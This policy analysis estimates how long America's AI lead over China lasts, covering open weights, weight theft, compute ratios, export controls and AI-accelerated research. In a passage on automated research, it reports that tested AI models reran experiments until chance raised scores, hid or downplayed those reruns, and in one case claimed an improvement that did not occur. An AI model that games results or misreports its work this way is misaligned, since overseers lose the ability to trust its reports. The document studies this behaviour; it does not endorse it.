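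Closing their models could also slow Chinese developers down, because they learn a lot from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used an architecture much like that of DeepSeek-V3, and Zhipu's GLM-5 used a method from DeepSeek that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, compared with three American companies that compete for the frontier. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its MiMo series of AI models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Traffic depends on price as much as ability, but it shows how quickly a new series can become useful.

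In the leader-follower model, Chinese companies' unaided pace includes what they learn from one another. If they stopped releasing their models' weights, and this cut that pace from 7 ECI points a year to 5 with nothing else changed, the steady lag would rise from seven months to nine. The effect would probably be smaller if the companies kept publishing their methods.

### Papers and technical reports

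A useful method published online can be used to train a frontier-sized model within months. In December 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published a description of Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot adapted it for large models and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half the compute of the standard method. By July, Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Zhipu had used it for GLM-4.5.

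American companies now publish much less about their best models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy and rivals' lack of experience at that scale may have contributed to GPT-4's long lead.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower cut off from all new methods for eight months would need twice as much compute to match a rival with the latest ones. American secrecy sets China back less than this, because Chinese developers find improvements themselves and share many of them.

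### People who move

Experienced researchers know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that information. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead research on its AI models, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. People also move from Chinese companies to American ones. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive, became a vice-president at Nvidia when it bought his company, according to Recode China AI.

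Nobody has measured how many months such a hire saves, but China's best developers don't seem to depend on people with American experience. In a 2025 Hoover Institution study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation.

Know-how moves more easily within the United States because California, where the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. This may be one reason American companies match each other sooner than Chinese companies match them.

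Know-how also moves through stolen documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Files like these help a rival build infrastructure, but the rival still has to train a model.

### Knowing that it can be done

Rivals can learn from a successful release that an approach is worth the money, even if they learn nothing else. Suppose a company has five ideas, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. Finding the right one will take six months on average. If a competitor's product shows which idea works, the company needs only two months. If the product shows only that one of the five works, the average is still six months, but the company is less likely to give up after the third failure.

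DeepSeek's quick response to o1-preview shows how much rivals can learn from a release alone. Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have had a similar effect in cybersecurity. Few outsiders could use it, but AsiaOne reports that it prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came close to it at building exploits, appeared on 14 August, just over four months after Anthropic's announcement. But Zhipu may have started developing it before the announcement.

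### Stolen weights

A model's weights are files, so a stolen copy performs as well as the original on suitable chips. The best-documented losses so far are leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

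In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribery, hacking and physical break-ins. They defined five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. They judged that defending against those states would take years of further investment and probably government help. Among other steps, they recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and protecting them even while the model is running.

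Model weights are large files, which makes them slower to steal over a network. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying that much over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about six hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it takes 26 days, which leaves more time to notice the theft. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025. These limits don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive.

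After a theft, the lead would grow back slowly as the leader trained better models. In the leader-follower model, if the American pace is 14 points a year and the unaided Chinese pace is 7, the gap would widen by at most 7 points a year.

| Steady lag before the theft | One year after | Two years after | Time to regain half the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.0 months | 5.7 months | 10 months |
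| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 5.3 months | 9.4 months | 33 months |

A long lead takes the longest to rebuild after a theft because it depends on the follower learning slowly, and the leader can pull ahead again only as fast as its own rate of progress exceeds the follower's own rate. These figures may even be optimistic, since a thief could use the stolen model to train the next one. A country with a 24-month lead would therefore lose more from a single theft than the United States would today, and its rivals would have more reason to attempt one.

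## Can an advantage in computing power preserve a lead?

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, but its best models are only months ahead. If chips were the only difference, a steady tenfold advantage would produce a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of more than 140-fold. China's actual lag has usually been shorter than 11 months, partly because Chinese developers rent chips abroad and don't have to repeat much of the leaders' research.

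### How large is the gap?

As evidence that the compute gap is widening, Anthropic compares Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire calculated these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by multiplying the number of chips he expected each company to make by the performance of each chip. He generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its computing power is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

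Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is close to McGuire's generous case. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) found that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

These figures compare two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers use many American chips.

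Anthropic also cites "one study" for the claim that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. The number most likely comes from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimated how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026. American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Chinese companies 167,000. If smugglers moved 4% of the American chips to China and buyers in the United States bought three quarters of the rest, the United States would acquire about 5.0 million and China about 443,000, a ratio of 11.2.

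That scenario combines a complete ban on sales with weak enforcement. Without smuggling, the ratio would be 31. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the same think tank, puts it at 21 to 49, depending on the numerical precision the chips use.

Developers use chips for several years, so the stock of chips matters more for today's models than one year's production. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States has nine to 12 times as much total AI computing power as China.

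Other ways of counting make the gap look smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, without adjusting for quality. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of data centers, including those not used for AI, and finds 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China.

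The largest American and Chinese sites also differ widely in computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest AI data centers, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is based on the power the campus's computers draw, inferred from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and the chips it contains, inferred from Huawei's sales.

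| Source | What it counts | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | 2.3 times |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 times |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | All AI chips, weighted by performance | 9 to 12 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute acquired in 2026, with smuggling | 11 to 12 times |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 against Horinger | 14 times |
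| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | about 25 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute acquired in 2026, without smuggling | 31 times |

For explaining the lag in models, the best figure is the stock weighted by performance, so the calculations below start from ten.

### From chips to months

Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. If an American company trains a model today and a Chinese company has a tenth of its compute, the requirement has to halve 3.3 times before the Chinese company can train an equally good model. That would take about 27 months at the central estimate, and between 17 and 47 months across the interval.

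This calculation assumes that the Chinese company never gets any more chips. But McGuire notes that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. The compute needed for a given capability also halves every eight months, which makes each chip 2.8 times as effective each year. Together, these trends multiply the leader's effective compute (chips times efficiency) by about 12 each year.

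If the follower's compute grows at the same rate and it uses equally good methods, the lag is

lag in years = ln(advantage)/ln(12)

Here "advantage" is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| American advantage in training compute | Lag if Chinese compute stays fixed | Lag if both grow 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 19 months | 8 months |
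| 10 times | 27 months | 11 months |
| 25 times | 37 months | 16 months |
| 144 times | 57 months | 24 months |

In the last column, each doubling of the advantage adds only a little over three months. Ending all smuggling would raise the Institute for Progress's ratio from 11 to 31 and add about five months, for a total lag of almost 17 months. A lead of that size, in the middle of Anthropic's range, would require China to gain nothing by renting chips or copying, and it would take years to develop because the ratio covers only newly acquired chips.

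Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why better efficiency helps both the leading developers and those behind them. Over time, more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability, which the paper calls the access effect. Each developer also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The developers that spend the most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and the others get them later.

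Efficiency gains don't remove the leader's advantage in computing power if the leader adopts them too. If a new method halves the compute that every model needs, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips can match an older model sooner, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

The follower may also benefit less from the same method, because some improvements help more at larger scale. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times from small experiments and published results. Most of the rest came from scale-dependent improvements, above all the switch from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

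If today's improvements also depend on scale, the compute a company needs will fall more slowly if it has little compute than if it is the leader. If its requirement halved every 12 months instead of every eight, a tenfold disadvantage would delay it by 40 months. But developers in both countries already use Transformers and train very large models, so the effect is probably much smaller between them than in the historical comparison.

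### Why is the observed lag shorter?

Under the formula, China's average lag of seven months corresponds to an advantage of a little over four times, less than half the advantage in national totals. One possible explanation is that the two countries' training runs are closer in size than their national totals. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports a forecast that running models would take up to two thirds of all AI compute this year. A Chinese company with fewer users could use a larger share of its chips for training.

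The evidence for this is weak. China also has popular products, such as ByteDance's Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users according to Everlyn and colleagues, and it divides its chips among dozens of developers. Published figures also show that Meta used 30.8 million chip hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times the 2.8 million DeepSeek used for V3. The chips had the same arithmetic speed, and V3 did better on several mathematics and coding tests, so DeepSeek caught up with Meta through efficiency rather than by matching the size of its run. American and Chinese companies now rarely publish such figures for their best models.

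Savings on research explain more of the observed lag. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. Suppose a leader uses 80 units of compute on experiments and 20 on the final training run. A follower that already knows which ideas worked might need only 20 units for experiments, and could then build the same model with 40 units instead of 100. A tenfold compute disadvantage would then act like a fourfold one, which reduces the lag to just under seven months. These numbers are hypothetical, so their match with the observed lag isn't evidence, but they show that ordinary savings could be enough to explain it. Distillation saves some of the same work.

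Chinese developers also use chips that national totals can miss. Careful estimates of China's stock are meant to include smuggled chips, but a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia or Thailand is usually counted under its owner's country. If the United States owned ten units of compute and China owned one, and Chinese companies rented one of the American units, the ratio of compute in use would be nine to two, or 4.5. The lag would again be about seven months.

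That much renting is hard to believe for China as a whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates of China's total, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. To double that total, Chinese companies would have to rent more than two data centers the size of Colossus 2. A single developer needs far less, and could train a much larger model by renting a cluster the size of Horinger, which would hardly change the national ratio.

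Renting and savings on research could together explain more than the whole difference. If they do, Chinese developers must face other handicaps, such as a chip supply divided among many companies and poor software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

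### The export controls in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, to China, but it has allowed some sales of the H200, from the previous generation. Under a rule from January 2026, the Commerce Department considers each application separately. Exports of a chip can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the seller has to certify that the exports won't delay orders for American customers. Estimates of how many H200s the rule allows range from about 800,000 to two million. The Institute for Progress calculates that one million H200s would give China about four times as much computing power as its own chipmakers could supply this year.

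Some of China's chip shortage is Beijing's own choice. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, but Beijing was slow to approve imports, and Nvidia paused production in March. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether to get the best chips now or rely on domestic ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* later reported that Nvidia's chief executive had confirmed the company's share of the Chinese market was zero.

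Remote access is a wider gap in export controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May, reports that licenses limit each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 H200s, but that renting chips has no such limit, even for the banned Blackwells. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, says that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

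American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, however, says the controls have expanded to cover cloud services. This may refer to May 2025 Commerce Department guidance, which said a cloud provider may need a license if it knows a Chinese customer will use a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That guidance doesn't stop ordinary commercial training.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are the hardest to evade. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories print their best chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to roughly five-nanometer technology until at least the end of the decade, while the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, moves to 1.6 nanometers and below. (Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space.) Anthropic and the Institute for Progress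 want to restrict sales of deep ultraviolet machines as well. Since December 2024, the United States has also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

Enforcement has had large failures. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Spent entirely on B300 chips at about $40,000 each, that sum would buy around 156,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Horinger's capacity. The true figure is probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

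On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute. Rhodium considers something in between more likely.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Chinese companies can't get enough chips, which is the simplest evidence that the controls slow China. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

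Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use a slower kind of memory, about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

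Ding thinks the controls could speed up China's chip industry, and he adds in ChinAI that they could lead the country to build supply chains that future controls can't reach. Huawei's sales fit his argument. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. A year and a half earlier, Nvidia had held most of China's AI chip market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips.

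DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after persistent technical problems, though it still used Ascend chips to run models. In December 2026, TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Chinese chips have become useful to one of the country's best developers. But Anthropic says the US government and the press have reported that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train the model that was its latest as of May 2026.

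Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says these chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

Export controls on Nvidia's chips can increase demand for Huawei's, but that can't raise Huawei's output much in the short term because the company is currently short of memory and advanced machines, not customers. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips even if Nvidia could sell freely. In the long term, though, guaranteed customers and higher revenue make it easier to invest in new factories.

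A ban on chip sales therefore gives Huawei customers, and a ban on chipmaking equipment limits what it can make for them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China could make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict and covers key equipment and components. If that is right, strict controls delay China's independence in chips by several years, easily long enough to matter for a lead in 2028. They would matter less on Ding's slower timetable.

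Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the idea that the United States can "lock in" its advantage in chips and cloud computing. Epoch AI, however, forecasts that Huawei won't catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It expects the gap in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get more computing power from each gigabyte.

### Compute for running models

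In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than America's advantage in total compute. Chinese models didn't catch up on the ECI. His argument about compute has become more important since then, because companies now use models as agents that work for hours on a task, and often run many of them at once.

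If the United States and China had equally good models that needed equal amounts of compute, the United States could run ten times as many agents with ten times as many chips. It could also use the extra compute to try hard problems more often. If an agent completes a cyberattack in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did in the British and American test, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Agents can also do AI research, so running more of them may help a country build better models.

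Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly to generate text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if priced at $20,000, offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but less than a third as much arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei is concentrating on chips for running models because it expects agents to create most of the demand.

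China can also make up for some of the shortage with models that need less compute per task. If a Chinese model did the same work with a third of the compute, a tenfold disadvantage in chips would shrink to a 3.3-fold disadvantage in work done. A lag measured in months wouldn't show this remaining gap, because benchmarks measure how well one model does on a fixed set of tasks, not how many copies a country can run.

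## Would AI that speeds up AI research widen or close the gap?

If AI makes research faster, the American lead will probably grow in capability points, but it will grow in months only if American developers speed up more than Chinese ones. In 2026 Anthropic may have been improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Even if the best American models improved twice as fast and Chinese developers' own pace stayed the same, a steady seven-month lag would grow only to about ten and a half months.

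### The argument that a lead compounds

A lead compounds when being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. The argument that AI research works this way has four steps.

1. Better AI models make AI research faster.
2. The leading developer can use its best model before its rivals have anything as good.
3. The leader also has more chips, so it can run more AI researchers and more experiments.
4. The leader therefore improves faster and has an even better model for the next round.

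Anthropic starts from the chips, arguing that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether AI software could improve faster and faster without any new chips. The answer depends on how much more efficient the software becomes when total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, for example by a factor of 2.3, the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If efficiency less than doubles, for example by a factor of 1.6, each doubling takes longer than the last. It is uncertain which of these cases describes AI research.

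The model includes only one developer, so what it implies about a lead depends on what one assumes about the rival. A rival with just as many chips that started five months later would speed up in the same way and stay five months behind.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, includes a Chinese rival that has too few chips and is about six months behind when Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model in early 2027. By that autumn, AI has made the American company's algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, yet the Chinese company is only two months behind. Theft keeps the lead far below 12 months despite the acceleration, although two months at that pace equals about eight years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate.

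### Has AI sped up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, as measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

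*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. But other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The 1.4 estimate is more relevant to a national lead, which depends on the best American model from any company.

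Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its gains come from knowledge that rivals could also use, and a leak would shorten its lead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might reach the threshold imminently.

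Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous. The rest needed at least three rounds of human instruction.

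On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October finding could both be true, because AI may help Google test, debug and release models sooner without making the models improve faster from year to year. The October finding is better evidence about overall pace because it came from an assessment of that question.

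It is easier to show that AI speeds up programming. Epoch AI studied 41 engineers who work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It estimated that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, an engineer did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built different things.

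METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, but many refused to take part in the experiment because they might have to work without AI. The programmers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so METR (2026) thought the experiment underestimated the speed-up.

Research output doesn't necessarily grow as much as code output. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers the case where the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck. If programming takes half of the researcher's time, even making it instant would at most double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

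### Can AI do research without people?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could rediscover a recent human invention. They gave 3,000 GPU hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them for a new way to improve an already trained model. They compared the results with a method that researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

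On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and Owen and Bye credited it with 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. A human would therefore have to check everything, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

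Newer models that had probably seen the published method still didn't fully match it. This suggests that a company trying to catch up can't yet get the full benefit of a rival's paper by handing it to an AI model, and that people still have to make the idea work.

Other tests also found weaknesses in judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in two case studies that agents make progress on tasks with easily checked answers but struggle with open-ended questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results from METR's own tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2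 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

These results are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI can make researchers faster without replacing them, and people at Anthropic still choose the questions and check the answers. Fable 5.2's unusually high ECI score also fits a faster pace, though the cause could have been AI, more chips or luck.

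### How much of the benefit stays with the leader?

The leader has a real but short head start in using AI for research. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. Chinese developers can use their own models for research, along with any American models they can access. Judging by ECI scores, Kimi K3 gave them, and anyone else with enough chips to run it, a research assistant about as good as the best American model from five months earlier.

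If a given level of AI speeds up research equally in both countries, China will get each speed-up a few months after the United States. The gap in points will grow as progress speeds up, but the lag in months will stay the same. The lag will grow only if Chinese developers get less out of the same level of AI, most likely because they have fewer chips to run it on.

The last acceleration in AI progress spread quickly. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. China's lag didn't grow steadily afterward. But that acceleration came from a method that others could copy once they knew it worked. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers also takes a lot of compute, which is harder to acquire.

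Compute may limit the leader as well. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. Training a large model takes months, and building a data center takes years. If half of a project's time went to waiting for experiments and AI made the other half ten times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate about runaway improvement relies on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to get better data.

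How long a lead would last depends partly on whether chips or ideas are the main limit on AI research. If chips are the main limit, automated research speeds up the leader less, but the follower can't easily catch up by automating its own research because it has fewer chips. If ideas are the main limit, the leader gains more from automation, but copying an idea is much cheaper for the follower than buying a data center.

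### Why months mislead when progress speeds up

The leader-follower model used earlier assumes an American pace of 14 ECI points a year, an unaided Chinese pace of 7 and a spillover rate of 0.86. The table shows where the lead would eventually settle if some of these rates doubled.

| What doubles | Steady gap | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 points | 7 months |
| American pace and unaided Chinese pace | 16.3 points | 7 months |
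| American pace only | 24.5 points | 10.5 months |
| American pace and spillover rate | 12.3 points | 5.3 months |
| All three | 8.2 points | 3.5 months |

When both countries' own pace doubles, the lag stays at seven months but the gap in capability doubles, so measuring the lag only in months would miss the change.

The spillover rate matters because AI can also speed up copying. A Chinese developer could have models read papers, reproduce methods and turn an American model's answers into training data. If AI made learning from the leader twice as fast, the lag would shrink even if American progress also became twice as fast and China's own research got no faster.

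The measured speed-ups are too small to produce a 12-month lead. If American models improved 1.4 times as fast as before and China's unaided pace did not change, China would have a steady lag of nine months. For a 12-month lag, American models would have to improve three and a half times as fast as before.

The backward-looking lag in months is even more misleading while the pace is changing, because it can fall at first even as the lead grows. If only the American pace doubled, after six months the gap would have grown from 8.2 points to almost 14, but the lag would have fallen from seven months to six, because the Americans had gained the latest points so quickly. The lag would take almost ten months to return to seven, and by then the gap would have doubled.

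Public models may understate how much progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's progress could look like a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting increase in pace, if only public models are counted. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Time given up for safety

A leader can also use its lead to proceed more cautiously. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require a freeze of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, according to Huxiu. During the freeze, a company couldn't use such a model to develop its successor.

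The progress lost to a 90-day freeze on using a new model depends on how much the model would have sped up research. If it would have made research 20% faster, the freeze loses 18 days of progress at the old pace, and three such freezes a year would lose almost two months. If the model would have doubled the pace, a single freeze loses 90 days. A freeze slows research only slightly while AI helps a little, but much more when AI does most of the research, which is also when caution matters most. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so they could keep using their own newest models during the freeze.

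A company that delays releasing a model to the public can still use it for research, and rivals can't learn from its answers. The later release shrinks the measured lead, but the real lead may grow.

If the United States stopped completely, the time China would need to catch up would depend on which country had sped up. In the leader-follower model, China would take almost ten months at today's rates, and the same if both countries' own pace had doubled. If only the American pace had doubled and the lead had reached its full 24.5 points, China would take about 19 months.

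### How to recognize a compounding lead

The best test of whether a lead is compounding is whether China speeds up when it reaches the level at which the United States sped up. A widening gap alone doesn't show compounding, because an ordinary lead also widens for a while after a jump or a permanent increase in the leader's pace.

Anthropic's faster progress dates from about October 2025, when the best American model had just over 150 points on Epoch AI's scale. China reached that level six months later, in April 2026. In the next 100 days, the best Chinese score rose by 6.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the United States over the equivalent period. China's apparently equal or greater acceleration depends entirely on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on the hundredth day. The day before, the Chinese gain was only 2.7 points.

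Fable 5.2 allows a longer test. A Chinese model should reach 174 points around May 2027 if Chinese developers follow the American path six months later, or around the end of September if they continue from Kimi K3 at Moonshot's earlier pace.

If China matched an American advance late, that would show it hadn't sped up as much as the United States, but the delay could still come from a single American jump. If the lead were compounding, China would take longer to match each American advance than the one before, for example six months, then nine, then 13. These growing lags would be evidence of compounding only if the American advantage in chips wasn't growing and China wasn't learning less from American models, because either change could lengthen the lag without any compounding.

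## Which indicators would show that a lead is eroding?

The most direct sign of an eroding lead would be Chinese developers matching each American advance more quickly than the last. Since September 2024, American records on the ECI have typically lasted about seven months before a Chinese model beat them. Chip supplies and access to American models can give earlier warning, while prices and market shares react later. The scheme below is a proposal based on data that several organizations already publish.

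### Early, current and late signs

Most of the data for these indicators exist. The page for Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* links to separate databases of AI models, chip sales, data centers, companies and polls. CAISI publishes test results with error margins, and Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates what each model costs per task.

| Timing | Indicator | Source | Updates | Sign of erosion | How it can mislead |
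|---|---|---|---|---|---|
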